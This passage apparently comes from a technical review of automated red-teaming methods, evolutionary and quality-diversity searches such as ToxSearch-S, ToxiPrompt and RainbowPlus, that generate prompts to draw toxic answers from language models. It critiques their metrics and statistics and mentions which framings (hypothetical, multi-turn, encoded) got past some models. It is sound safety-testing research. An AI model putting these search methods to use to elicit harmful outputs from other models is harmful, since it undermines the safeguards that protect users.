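Lee and Lee (2026), in *ToxiPrompt*, do without a grid and work on variety and toxicity one after the other. They train a prompt generator based on Llama 3.2 1B, at first with no toxicity score at all. The reward is novelty within each batch of prompts:

$$\text{novelty}(p) = \alpha\,N_{\text{meaning}}(p) + (1-\alpha)\,N_{\text{wording}}(p)$$

$N_{\text{meaning}}$ rises as the prompt's embedding becomes less similar to those of the other prompts in the batch. $N_{\text{wording}}$ rises as the prompt shares fewer phrases with the others and uses a wider vocabulary. The default $\alpha$ is 0.6. A separate model then paraphrases the prompts, and the program keeps the most novel versions.

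Training for toxicity starts from these prompts. The target model answers each new prompt several times, and the highest toxicity score among the answers goes into the reward. The reward still includes novelty, and a penalty that weakens as training continues keeps the generator close to its earlier, varied behaviour.

Lee and Lee choose the final generator by the harmonic mean of its diversity $D$ and toxicity $T$, $2DT/(D+T)$, which is low whenever either number is low. A generator with a diversity of 0.9 and a toxicity of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.50 but a harmonic mean of 0.18.

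The evaluation measured diversity as one minus Self-BLEU and toxicity with Perspective. ToxiPrompt scored 0.97 for diversity and 0.651 for toxicity, a harmonic mean of 0.779. CALM, the best of four other trained generators, scored 0.768 and 0.610, a harmonic mean of 0.680, so most of the improvement is in diversity. Three people also rated 20 answers per method, drawn from each method's 30 most harmful. ToxiPrompt's answers averaged 0.85 for harmfulness and CALM's averaged 0.52. These ratings are useful because they check the top-ranked answers, where a classifier's false positives tend to be concentrated.

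The toxicity of 0.651 isn't comparable with *ToxSearch*'s peak of 0.603. The 0.651 is an average over prompts of the highest score among several answers to each prompt, while 0.603 is the highest score of any single answer in ten runs.

Lee and Lee attribute the result to separating exploration from toxicity, but their experiments don't isolate that choice. They removed or changed five parts of the method, including the paraphrasing and the weakening penalty, and each change lowered both diversity and toxicity. None of the five versions combined exploration and toxicity in a single stage from the start. They also didn't compare their method with Rainbow Teaming or another grid-based method.

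Self-BLEU, the diversity score, compares only wording, which is a poor guide to what a prompt asks for. Grids were meant to avoid this weakness. Wang and colleagues similarly object that a large embedding distance between two prompts doesn't guarantee a different attack style or risk category.

### What named categories miss, and what they make countable

The main objection to a descriptor grid is that it finds only the kinds of weakness its designers named. If a model has a weakness that fits none of the categories, the program doesn't search for it, and if a prompt reveals it by accident, the program files that prompt under the wrong label or discards it for a more typical one. Dang and colleagues list this as a limitation of RainbowPlus, because someone has to define the axes by hand before the search starts.

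The objection applies especially to toxicity. The 14 categories that Wang and colleagues took from Llama Guard include hate, defamation and threats, but not plain rudeness. An answer that swears at a user and calls them stupid is toxic by Jigsaw's definition, but it doesn't demean anyone for their race or religion or help with a crime. Llama Guard would probably give it a low score, so a search could cover all 154 cells without showing that the model insults people.

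More categories would help with omissions that someone has thought of, but the number of cells grows quickly because the category counts are multiplied together. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) used six attack strategies, six ways of encoding text and six ranges of prompt length, which makes 216 cells. With a population of 30 over 30 generations, the search could test about 900 prompts, or roughly four per cell if spread evenly. It filled 36 cells, or 16.7 percent.

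Despite this objection, named cells are useful because testers can count and compare them. Two testers with the same grid can see which categories each has covered, and a developer can see where a model fails. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* makes this case against treating a model's safety as a single number. Its fitness score was 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous answer and at least 0.8 for compliance. The best score was 0.8 for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above 0.4. The best score alone would make the first two models look equally weak, but the grid showed that GPT-4o mini was weak against hypothetical and multi-turn framing and Gemini 2.0 Flash against encoded direct requests.

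Fixed cells also allow comparisons over time. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) applied the same grid of strategies, encodings and harm categories to successive generations of Google's Gemma models. The researchers scored every answer with a single judge model on their own hardware, which avoids the unannounced updates that affect Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool.

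Comparing coverage or QD-Scores between searches requires the same grid, the same labelling model and a similar number of evaluations. For example, if one search covers 96 percent of 154 cells and another covers 16.7 percent of 216 cells, it is almost impossible to tell from those figures which search was better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different list of attack styles could change their QD-Scores.

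An empty cell means that the search never produced a prompt of that kind, not that the model resisted one. The paper describes Claude's refusals as robust "across all strategies", but most combinations of strategy, encoding and length went untested. A useful map would distinguish cells with a failure, cells where the model refused every attempt, and cells the search never reached.

*ToxSearch-S*, Shelar's version with species, groups similar prompts as they appear, so it doesn't need named categories. But two runs can form different species, so there is no shared list of cells to count.

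## How species of prompts are formed during the search

In *ToxSearch-S*, prompts compete mainly with members of their own species, so one successful species can't displace all the others. The approach comes from niching, an older branch of evolutionary computation that looks for several good solutions in a single run.

### Fitness sharing

Researchers often picture a search problem as a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's fitness. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm tends to end up on one peak even if there are several. *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) describes a niche as a peak, with its height representing the resources available there, and a species as a group of similar individuals.

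The best-known niching method, fitness sharing, makes crowded peaks less attractive. It divides an individual's fitness by the approximate number of similar individuals in the population, as if they had to share a limited supply of food. Casas (2015), in *Genetic Algorithms for multimodal optimization*, gives the formula as

$$F'(i) = \frac{F(i)}{\sum_j sh(d(i,j))}, \qquad sh(d) = \begin{cases} 1 - (d/\sigma)^{\alpha} & \text{if } d \le \sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

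Here $F(i)$ is the fitness of individual $i$, $d(i,j)$ is its distance from individual $j$, and $\sigma$ is the niche radius, beyond which two individuals don't share fitness. The exponent $\alpha$ is usually 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and a radius of 0.2, a neighbour at a distance of 0.05 counts as 0.75 of an individual, and one at 0.3 doesn't count. Each individual also counts as 1 in its own total.

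Suppose 90 individuals are at the top of a peak with a fitness of 0.60, and 10 are at the top of a distant peak with a fitness of 0.30. The population stays at 100, and individuals have offspring in proportion to their fitness.

| | High peak | Low peak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals at the start | 90 | 10 |
| Fitness of each | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Expected number after one generation, without sharing | 95 | 5 |
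| Shared fitness of each | 0.60 / 90 = 0.0067 | 0.30 / 10 = 0.030 |
| Expected number after one generation, with sharing | 67 | 33 |

Without fitness sharing, the ratio of individuals on the high peak to those on the low peak doubles every generation, and after four generations the expected number on the low peak is below one. With sharing, the individuals on a peak have a combined fitness equal to its height, however many there are. The population therefore settles at the ratio of the heights, two to one, and both peaks stay occupied.

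The main weakness of the method is the niche radius. Setting it well requires knowing how far apart the peaks are, and Sareni and Krähenbühl point out that this is seldom known in real problems. A single radius also assumes that the peaks are about equally spaced. One of their test functions has peaks at roughly 0.08, 0.25, 0.45, 0.68 and 0.93. With a radius of 0.2, individuals on the first two peaks would share fitness with each other, but individuals on any other pair of peaks would not. *ToxSearch-S* has a similar problem because it uses one distance threshold for every species.

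It doesn't divide fitness, though. Its limit of 25 prompts per species is closer to clearing, another niching method, which lets the best few members of each niche keep their full fitness and sets the others' to zero. Casas considers crowding the only niching method that researchers widely accept as effective in general. In crowding, each new individual competes with a similar one for a place.

### Why new lineages need protection

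Shelar and Desell cite NEAT, an algorithm for evolving small neural networks, as a precedent for the distance they use to form species. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, introduced NEAT in 2002. It changes both the strengths of a network's connections and the connections themselves. Each new connection gets a serial number, so the program can tell which connections two networks have in common. The distance between two networks is

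$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3 \overline{W}$$

$E$ and $D$ count the connections that only one of the networks has. $E$ counts those with serial numbers beyond the other network's range, and $D$ counts those within it. $\overline{W}$ is the average difference in strength between matching connections. $N$ is the number of connections in the larger network, although NEAT can set $N$ to 1 when both networks are small.

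In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set $c_1$ and $c_2$ to 1 and $c_3$ to 0.4, with a species threshold of 3.0. For two small networks with $E = 1$, $D = 2$ and an average strength difference of 0.5, the distance is 1 + 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2. This is above the threshold, so the networks are too different to share a species.

A new connection usually makes a network worse at first, because its strength hasn't had time to adjust. NEAT has the network compete mainly with similar ones, because in a single population it would probably die out before the connection became useful. NEAT also divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, a simple form of fitness sharing that keeps a large species from taking over.

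Stanley and Miikkulainen tested how much species help on a simulated task of balancing two poles on a moving cart. Full NEAT evaluated 3,600 networks on average before finding a solution, and it never failed. Without species, it evaluated an average of 25,600 networks in successful runs, and 25 percent of runs failed.

That comparison overstates what species contribute by themselves. NEAT normally starts with the simplest possible networks and adds connections, but the additions wouldn't survive without species, so the version without species started with random structures. Another version started with random structures but kept species, and it needed 23,033 networks and failed 5 percent of the time. With 20 runs each, that is five failures without species and one with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Species may have helped mostly by letting NEAT start with simple networks.

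Prompts don't grow from a minimal structure, so this experiment is only weak evidence that a prompt search needs species. There is still some reason to protect new prompts, because in *ToxSearch* they scored lower than their parents on average. If the first prompt on a new subject scores 0.15 while an established family scores 0.50, the subject might need several rounds of rewriting to catch up, and without protection those rounds may never happen.

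### The objective of ToxSearch-S

Shelar and Desell want the search to form species that make this sum as large as possible:

$$q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_k$$

Here $k$ is the number of species and $q_i$ is the best score in species $i$. The average distance between the species' leaders, $D_{\text{inter}}$, must also be at least a set minimum, $\theta_{\text{diversity}}$. If the leaders of three species score 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, the sum is 1.35. Raising the weakest leader to 0.40 adds as much to the sum as raising the strongest to 0.70, so the objective rewards progress on every species. It resembles the QD-Score of a descriptor grid, with species in place of cells.

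*ToxSearch-S* can create more species, whereas a grid has a fixed number of cells. If a species whose leader scores 0.60 splits in two, and the best prompt in the new half scores 0.58, the sum of leaders' scores rises by 0.58 although the search has found nothing new. The separation requirement is a weak safeguard because $D_{\text{inter}}$ is an average over many pairs of species, and two very similar species barely change it.

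The requirement describes what Shelar and Desell want from the search, but the program doesn't enforce it. Their list of settings gives no value for $\theta_{\text{diversity}}$, and the program only records $D_{\text{inter}}$ in its log. The rules for forming species determine what the search does.

### How prompts form species

The search begins by scoring the 100 seed questions and sorting them from highest to lowest. The top question becomes the first leader. Each of the others joins the nearest leader if the distance is below 0.25, and otherwise becomes the leader of a new group. This method, called leader-follower clustering, doesn't require choosing the number of groups beforehand. Groups of at least five become species, and the remaining questions go to the reserve pool. With Shelar and Desell's chosen settings, the seeds formed seven species, and 56 of the 100 questions went to the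 pool.

After each later batch of prompts, the program takes the following steps:

1. It sorts the new prompts by fitness and compares each one with all the leaders. A prompt joins the nearest species if its leader is less than 0.25 away. Otherwise it goes to the reserve pool.
2. A new member that outscores its leader becomes the leader.
3. The program looks for groups in the reserve pool in the same way as at the start, and any group of five or more becomes a species.
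4. If two leaders are less than 0.25 apart, their species merge and the higher-scoring leader stays.
5. If a species has more than 25 members, the lowest scorers move to an archive.
6. Members that are now 0.25 or more from their leader return to the reserve pool.
7. A species that has gone seven generations without a new best score freezes, and it supplies no more parents unless the search runs out of active species.

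The reserve pool holds up to 500 unusual prompts, giving the search time to find similar ones. If the pool overflows, the program trims it with NSGA-II, a standard algorithm for pursuing two goals at once. Here, NSGA-II favours prompts that score high and are far from the existing leaders.

A species can move when its leader changes. Suppose a species has formed around a question about bread, and a question about pastry joins it at a distance of 0.24. If the pastry question outscores the leader, it becomes the new centre, and the bread questions that are too far from it return to the pool. The search scores each prompt only once, so the pastry question may have outscored the leader because of one lucky answer. Such an answer can change which prompts are grouped together as well as which one ranks first.

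The merging and freezing rules had little effect in practice. Shelar and Desell recorded no merges in any of their 21 runs. This is surprising, because a merge should follow whenever a new prompt is within 0.25 of two leaders and outscores the nearer one. Either no prompt met these conditions, or the program failed to count the merges. They also report that few species seem to have stalled or frozen within the budget of 1,000 evaluations, so the freezing rule has not really been tested.

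The description of freezing is also inconsistent. According to the text, a species moves closer to freezing only when it supplies parents and fails to improve. In the pseudocode, every species without a new best score moves closer, whether or not it supplied parents. Under the pseudocode's rule, a new species could freeze after seven generations without having had a chance to improve.

#### Parents from the same species or different ones

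*ToxSearch-S* keeps the three parent-selection modes of *ToxSearch* but applies them to species. The default mode picks parents from one species, exploitation concentrates on the best species, and exploration mixes parents from different species. The published rule lists exploration first, which suggests that it takes priority when the conditions for exploration and exploitation both hold, whereas *ToxSearch* gives priority to exploitation.

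Older work supports choosing parents mostly from the same species. Sareni and Krähenbühl note that crossover between different niches often produces poor offspring. Combining parts of good solutions to two different problems seldom gives a good solution to either. A language model could combine prompts better than a program splices bit strings. The exploration mode relies on this possibility without a separate test of it.

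The differences from NEAT affect how much protection a new lineage gets.

| | NEAT | *ToxSearch-S* |
|---|---|---|
| What represents a species | A random member from the previous generation | The highest-scoring member |
| Which species a newcomer joins | The first that is close enough | The nearest that is close enough |
| What happens if none is close enough | It starts a species at once | It waits in the reserve pool for a group of five |
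| How species stay small | Members share fitness | At most 25 members |
| When a stalled species stops reproducing | After 15 generations | After 7 generations |

In NEAT, a new kind of network immediately forms its own species, which gets offspring in proportion to its shared fitness. In *ToxSearch-S*, a new kind of prompt forms a species only when there are four others similar to it. Shelar and Desell's notation includes the reserve pool in the parent population, but they define the three parent-selection modes only in terms of species, so it is unclear how often a prompt in the pool can become a parent. A lone prompt may need offspring to reach the five prompts required for a species.

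### The ensemble distance

The distance behind all these rules combines the text of two prompts with the scores of the answers they drew:

$$d_{\text{ensemble}} = 0.7\, d_{\text{genotype}} + 0.3\, d_{\text{phenotype}}$$

Evolutionary biologists call an organism's genes its genotype and its observable traits its phenotype. Here the genotype is the prompt's text, and $d_{\text{genotype}}$ is the embedding distance from the background section, which converts cosine similarity to a scale from 0 to 1. The phenotype is the list of eight scores that Perspective gave the answer. For two prompts $u$ and $v$ with score lists $\mathbf{s}_u$ and $\mathbf{s}_v$,

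$$d_{\text{phenotype}} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{s}_u - \mathbf{s}_v \rVert}{\sqrt{8}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of the eight squared differences. Dividing it by $\sqrt{8}$ makes the result 1 when one answer's eight scores are all 0 and the other's are all 1.

Suppose the leader of a species is "How do I bake bread without yeast?" and its answer scores 0.02 on each of the eight attributes. The table shows where three new prompts would be placed, using made-up similarities and scores.

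| New prompt | Cosine similarity to leader | Genotype distance | Answer | Phenotype distance | Ensemble distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can replace yeast in a loaf? | 0.70 | 0.15 | Polite | 0.010 | 0.108 | Joins |
| Can I make a loaf with no yeast? | 0.70 | 0.15 | Abusive | 0.478 | 0.248 | Joins |
| How do I patch a bicycle tyre? | 0.10 | 0.45 | Polite | 0.010 | 0.318 | Reserve pool |

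The abusive answer scores 0.80 for toxicity, insult and profanity and 0.02 on the other five attributes. Its prompt still joins a species whose leader drew a polite answer, and becomes the new leader because it scores higher. The bicycle question goes into the pool because its text is different, even though it drew an answer just like the original leader's.

A difference in toxicity alone wouldn't put two prompts with the same wording into different species. If one answer had a toxicity score of 0 and the other a score of 1, with no other differences, the phenotype distance would be $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.354. This is multiplied by 0.3, so it would add only 0.106 to the total distance.

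### Text almost entirely determines the distance

Shelar and Desell claimed in January 2026 that the species are "behaviorally differentiated niches rather than superficial lexical variants", and they repeated the claim in the version published at the GECCO conference in July. If they are right, the target model responds differently to different species, which would make the species more useful to a tester than groups of similar questions.

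Shelar and Desell's later calibration gives reason to doubt it. They measured the distances between all 4,950 pairs of seed questions and found a median genotype distance of 0.434 and a median phenotype distance of 0.022. After weighting, the text contributes 0.7 × 0.434 = 0.304 to a typical distance and the answer's scores contribute 0.3 × 0.022 = 0.007, so behaviour supplies about 2 percent of the total. Shelar and Desell don't make this calculation, but it follows from their medians.

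The phenotype distance was small on average, and it also varied too little from pair to pair to decide which prompts were close. Its standard deviation was 0.016, or 0.005 after weighting, compared with 0.055, or 0.039 after weighting, for the genotype distance. The ensemble distance also had a standard deviation of 0.039, almost exactly what the genotype distance alone would give.

Behaviour could matter more during the search than it did among the seeds for two reasons. First, Shelar and Desell averaged each question's scores over seven runs for the calibration, which removes some of the variation between single answers. Second, evolved prompts draw more toxic answers than the seeds do. If the toxicity, insult and profanity scores of two answers each differ by 0.4, the phenotype contributes 0.073 to the total distance, or about a fifth of it at a typical text distance. But about 95 percent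 of the prompts in the January runs still scored 0.30 or less.

The eight scores also capture only a narrow part of a model's behaviour. A polite refusal and polite instructions for a crime would both score near zero on every attribute, so the distance between them would be small, even though whether the model refuses or helps may be the most important difference between two answers in a safety test.

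#### What a threshold of 0.25 allows

With a typical phenotype distance, a prompt joins a species if

$$0.7\, d_{\text{genotype}} + 0.3 \times 0.022 < 0.25$$

which means a genotype distance below about 0.348, or a cosine similarity above about 0.30. The median similarity between two seeds was only 0.13, so a member does have to be closer to its leader than an average question. It can still be far from a paraphrase. A species is better understood as a loose subject area than as a family of rewordings, and some of its members may have little in common beyond their leader.

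Shelar and Desell address a related concern, that species could join into long chains. With an ordinary distance, a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Their genotype distance can violate this rule because cosine distance does. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the direct genotype distance between the outer two is 0.5, but the two steps through the middle add up to 0.293.

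They prove a weaker rule, that the direct distance between two prompts is at most twice the length of a detour through a third. If one leader is less than 0.25 from each of two others, those two are at most 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1 apart. No distance can exceed 1, so at this threshold the rule excludes nothing, although they present it as a limit on merge chains. The problem may be minor in practice, since the ordinary triangle inequality held for all 161,700 sets of three seeds.

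### The case for 0.7 and 0.3

Shelar and Desell chose the weights by grouping the seeds with each of six pairs at a threshold of 0.25. The last column of the table, which is not their work, shows the lowest cosine similarity at which a prompt could join a leader when the phenotype distance between them is 0.022.

| Genotype weight | Phenotype weight | Median distance | Pairs below 0.25 | Species | Questions in reserve pool | Lowest similarity allowed |
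|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.434 | 0.6% | 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.393 | 1.2% | 2 | 90 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.352 | 2.9% | 4 | 80 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.311 | 7.9% | 7 | 56 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.270 | 27.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.229 | 79.7% | 5 | 7 | 0.04 |

They argue that using text alone produces no species, and that weighting the text and the answers' scores equally groups too many prompts together. On this reading, the scores add information that the text lacks.

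The experiment can't show that, because changing the weights also changes how strict the threshold is in effect. The phenotype distances are tiny, so moving weight from genotype to phenotype shrinks almost every total distance, and more prompts fall within the fixed threshold. Reducing the genotype weight from 1.0 to 0.7 therefore has nearly the same effect as using genotype distance alone and raising the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.35.

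The text distances reproduce most of the pattern even when every pair is given the same phenotype distance, 0.022. If the text distances followed a normal distribution with the published mean of 0.429 and standard deviation of 0.055, the share of pairs below the threshold would be about 7 percent at a genotype weight of 0.7, 31 percent at 0.6 and 81 percent at 0.5. The reported shares are 7.9, 27.2 and 79.7 percent. The fit is worse at higher genotype weights, where few pairs qualify.

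Shelar and Desell also report that the rank correlation between the ensemble distance and its phenotype part rises from 0.10 at a genotype weight of 0.9 to 0.23 at 0.7. The correlation is still low at the chosen weights, and its increase doesn't show that the groups became better, because a component's correlation with the total usually rises with its weight.

A fairer comparison would adjust the threshold for each pair of weights so that the same share of seed pairs, say 7.9 percent, always fell below it. If text alone then produced about seven species with mostly the same members, the phenotype would contribute almost nothing. A measure of success other than the number of species would also help. Shelar and Desell describe seven species with 56 questions left over as the intended result, but don't explain why that is better than ten species with 12 left over.

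### Other evidence that species differ in behaviour

The January paper supports its claim with a separation ratio, the average distance between species divided by the average distance within them. The ratio ranged from 1.69 to 2.28 over five runs, with a mean of 1.93. Shelar and Desell calculated it from the embeddings of the prompts, not from the answers or their scores, so it can only show that the text of the prompts differs between species.

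A ratio above 1 is also almost inevitable. The algorithm puts prompts that are close to a leader in that leader's species and distant ones elsewhere, so distances within a species will be smaller than those between species even if the groups have no deeper meaning. In the seven runs of the later study that used a single process, the average distance between leaders ended at 0.316 to 0.343. Two randomly chosen seeds were 0.307 apart on average, so the leaders differed from one another only slightly more than ordinary questions from the starting set did.

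The January paper's other evidence is that the species have different distributions of toxicity scores. This evidence does concern the answers, and suggests that some groups of prompts draw more toxic replies than others. The paper shows the differences in a chart of ten species groups but reports no statistical test. Prompts on different subjects would probably have different average scores even if the program had grouped them by text alone, so the chart doesn't show that including the phenotype made the species better reflect the model's behaviour.

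Behaviour also influences species because the highest-scoring member becomes the leader, which determines which prompts can stay. Toxicity therefore matters to where a species is centred, even though it has little effect on the distances. A direct test of the phenotype's role would be to shuffle the lists of scores among the prompts, keep the original fitness values and leaders, and group the prompts again. If most prompts stayed in the same species, the target model's behaviour would have had little effect on the grouping.

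## Whether speciation finds more: the comparisons of January and June 2026

Even if species are mostly groups of similar questions, keeping them apart might help the search reach more toxic answers, or toxic answers on more subjects, than it would if all prompts competed together. Shelar and Desell tested this twice in 2026. In January, *ToxSearch-S* reached a much higher peak toxicity than *ToxSearch*, but the advantage disappeared in June, when both methods scored the same number of prompts.

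### January: a much higher peak

Shelar ran each method five times for 50 generations. Both methods started from 100 questions, used Llama 3.1 8B as both the prompt generator and the target model, and used Perspective scores as fitness.

| | *ToxSearch* | *ToxSearch-S* |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in the five runs | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Median of the ten highest scores | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 95th percentile | 0.31 | 0.30 |

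The two methods produced nearly identical scores for most prompts. About 95 percent of prompts in both scored 0.31 or less, so the advantage of *ToxSearch-S* lies entirely in the top few percent. That advantage would still matter to a tester looking for rare failures, but it rests on very few answers. The 0.73 is the maximum over all five runs, so a single answer could account for it. The median of the top ten is better evidence only if those prompts differ from each other. The scores appear to be pooled across runs, in which case all ten could be variants of one question.

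If the two methods were equally good, *ToxSearch-S* would still produce the best of the ten runs half the time. The size of the gap, 0.26, is more informative than its direction, and can be compared with earlier results for *ToxSearch*. In 2025, Shelar and Desell reached 0.60 with *ToxSearch*, also after 50 generations from 100 questions, but it peaked at 0.47 in the comparison with *ToxSearch-S*. That difference is half as large as the reported benefit of species. However, the 2025 figure is the best of ten runs instead of five, and the target model may have been compressed differently.

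Shelar writes that *ToxSearch-S* consistently reached higher peaks than *ToxSearch*, but reports neither the peak of each run nor a statistical test. The individual peaks would resolve much of the uncertainty. If all five *ToxSearch-S* runs had peaked higher than all five *ToxSearch* runs, a standard rank test would give a p-value of 0.008.

The methods may also have scored different numbers of prompts over fifty generations, because the number of new prompts depends on how many parents the search picks and how many rewrites are invalid or duplicated. The paper doesn't report how many prompts each method scored. Sampling more prompts would hardly explain the gap by chance alone, since ten times as many prompts raised the expected peak by only 0.03 in the bell-curve example above. But an evolutionary search can also use the extra prompts as starting points for better ones.

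One sentence in the January paper gives *ToxSearch-S* a maximum toxicity of 1.0, which contradicts the 0.73 in the paper's abstract and conclusion. The sentence is about a cumulative chart, which shows the share of prompts that score at or below each value. The curve on such a chart always ends at 1.0, so the 1.0 may be a misreading of the vertical axis.

### Wider topics, but topics of what?

To compare variety, Shelar sorted the prompts from both methods into topics with BERTopic, a program that groups texts by their embeddings. He counted the topics each method covered and calculated the effective number of topics:

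$$N_1 = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of prompts on topic $t$. If four topics each have a quarter of the prompts, $N_1$ is 4. If one topic has 85 percent of the prompts and the other three have 5 percent each, $N_1$ is only 1.8.

*ToxSearch-S* did better on both measures. However, the analysis included low-scoring prompts and, for *ToxSearch-S*, the reserve pool, which holds prompts unlike the rest. Unusual prompts would therefore raise both numbers even if they drew non-toxic answers. The result shows that *ToxSearch-S* kept prompts on more topics, but not that it found toxic answers on more topics. Counting only the topics of prompts above some score, such as 0.40, would have tested that.

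### June: the same number of prompts for every method

In June, Shelar and Desell limited every run to 1,000 scored prompts and increased the runs per method to seven. They also added RainbowPlus, the method by Dang and colleagues that stores several prompts in each cell of a grid.

Two of their measures follow the best score found so far. If $f_j$ is the score of the $j$-th prompt, the best score after $i$ prompts is

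$$f_i^{*} = \max_{j \le i} f_j$$

The best score at budget is the last value of this curve, $f_{1000}^{*}$. The area under the curve also depends on how early the search found its high scores. Two invented searches with five prompts each show the difference.

| | Scores in order | Best so far | Best at budget | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early riser | 0.10, 0.50, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.85 |
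| Late riser | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Both searches end at a score of 0.60, but the one that rises earlier has nearly twice the area under its curve. A tester who had to stop after three prompts would have found a score of 0.50 with that search and 0.20 with the other.

The other two metrics measure how varied each run's most toxic prompts are. Semantic spread is higher when the prompts' embeddings are further apart. The cluster count comes from DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where several prompts lie within a small radius of each other and treats isolated prompts as noise.

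These two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose three searches each find six prompts, and DBSCAN uses a radius of 0.10 and requires at least two prompts to form a cluster.

| Prompts found | Distances between prompts | Average distance | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each on bread, football, tax, opera, gardening and astronomy | 0.45 for every pair | 0.45 | 0 |
| Two on bread, two on soup and two on cheese | 0.05 on the same food, 0.25 otherwise | 0.21 | 3 |
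| Six rewordings of one question about bread | 0.05 for every pair | 0.05 | 1 |

The first set is the most varied by any ordinary standard, yet it has no clusters, because DBSCAN counts a subject only if the search has found close variants of a prompt on it. Requiring this repetition can be useful, since several similar prompts that all draw toxic answers are better evidence of a real weakness than one prompt that may have succeeded by chance. But a search can also get a low count because its prompts are all very different from each other.

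### RainbowPlus led, and species had no clear advantage

*ToxSearch-S* has the lowest median peak, *ToxSearch* the next lowest and RainbowPlus the highest. The table converts Shelar and Desell's effect sizes to the scale used for EvoTox, the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the three comparisons made on each measure.

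| | *ToxSearch-S* beats *ToxSearch* | *ToxSearch-S* beats RainbowPlus | *ToxSearch* beats RainbowPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score at budget | 0.22 (p = 0.19) | 0.18 (p = 0.17) | 0.29 (p = 0.20) |
| Area under the curve | 0.14 (p = 0.035) | 0.10 (p = 0.033) | 0.12 (p = 0.035) |
| Semantic spread | 0.76 (p = 0.13) | 0 (p = 0.002) | 0 (p = 0.002) |
| Cluster count | 0.79 (p = 0.14) | 0.89 (p = 0.046) | 0.62 (p = 0.43) |

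The first column matters most for judging the effect of species, because *ToxSearch* is the method closest to the same search without them. The only significant difference in that column is in the area under the curve, and it favours *ToxSearch*. *ToxSearch-S* usually had a wider spread and more clusters, but with seven runs per method those differences could be due to chance.

Shelar and Desell describe the peaks as comparable, but the test was too weak to show that they are equal. With seven runs per method and three comparisons, one method had to beat another in about 90 percent of pairings of their runs for the difference in peaks to count as significant. *ToxSearch* beat *ToxSearch-S* in 78 percent, so it may have a real advantage, or the peaks may be similar. In either case, the June comparison does not support January's finding that species raise the peak.

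RainbowPlus had a wider spread than both other methods in every pairing of runs. *ToxSearch-S* had more clusters than RainbowPlus, and Shelar and Desell conclude that it finds many separate "behavioral modes". But the cluster count, like the separation ratio, uses only the prompts' embeddings, so it can't show differences in the target model's behaviour. The statistical support is also weak, because the p-value of 0.046 is corrected for the three pairs of methods but not for the four measures, and correcting for both would raise it above 0.05.

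### Lower pressure or slower search

*ToxSearch-S* took significantly longer than the other two methods to find high scores. Shelar and Desell say its lower curve indicates "lower cumulative search pressure" and present this as a favourable result alongside its competitive peak.

The idea behind this is sensible. In evolutionary computation, selection pressure is how strongly the choice of parents favours high scorers. Dividing the population into species deliberately reduces that pressure, which can preserve weaker candidates that later lead to better ones. But the area under the curve measures how quickly the best score rose, and a low value can have other causes. For example, the search may have used its evaluations on species that were never going to produce toxic answers. For a tester with 1,000 evaluations, it is plainer to say that *ToxSearch-S* was slower.

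The curve changes only when an answer sets a new record, so a lower curve also doesn't mean that the search drew less toxic text overall. A search whose five answers score 0.50, 0, 0, 0 and 0 has an area of 2.0 and an average score of 0.10. One whose answers all score 0.30 has a smaller area, 1.2, but three times the average. To show that a search exposes people to less abuse while reaching the same top score, researchers would have to average all its scores.

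Greater variety could instead explain the slower progress. Lee and Lee describe a persistent trade-off in which more diverse prompts often draw less toxic answers. But in June, RainbowPlus had both the widest spread and the fastest rise, so variety doesn't necessarily slow the search. Shelar and Desell attribute part of RainbowPlus's spread to the way it rewrites whole sentences, whereas *ToxSearch-S* tends to change prompts gradually. The slower progress may therefore be due less to speciation than to these small changes. Using RainbowPlus's rewriting method in *ToxSearch-S* would test this, because the two searches would then differ mainly in how they store prompts and choose parents.

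#### Is 1,000 evaluations too few?

Shelar and Desell reply that their budget covers only the early and middle part of a search. A species forms only after several similar prompts have appeared, and it needs several rounds of changes to improve, so a fair test would run for much longer. With 20 species, 1,000 evaluations allow an average of only about 50 prompts per species, even counting prompts that never join a species.

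The reply is reasonable, but it fits badly with the January result. *ToxSearch* would score very roughly 1,000 prompts in 50 generations, judging by the number of operators and the share of invalid rewrites in the 2025 paper. That is about as many as in June. If species need far more prompts than that to improve the search, *ToxSearch-S* should not have been so far ahead in January, unless it scored many more prompts than the baseline.

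If the reply is right that species help late in the search, the best-so-far curve of *ToxSearch-S* should eventually cross that of *ToxSearch*. In a November comparison with 2,000 evaluations per run, Shelar and Desell found a median top-50 fitness of 0.60 without species and 0.63 to 0.80 with them, but they had changed both the fitness score and the way species form. Nobody has yet extended the June comparison itself. Until someone does, a tester with a small budget has little reason to prefer *ToxSearch-S* for finding high scores.

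### Four workers, twice as many species

Shelar and Desell also spread *ToxSearch-S* over several processes. A master process keeps the population and the species, while workers write new prompts, get the target model's answers and have them scored. The workers don't wait for each other, and the master sorts their results into species in batches. Each setup had seven runs of 1,000 evaluations.

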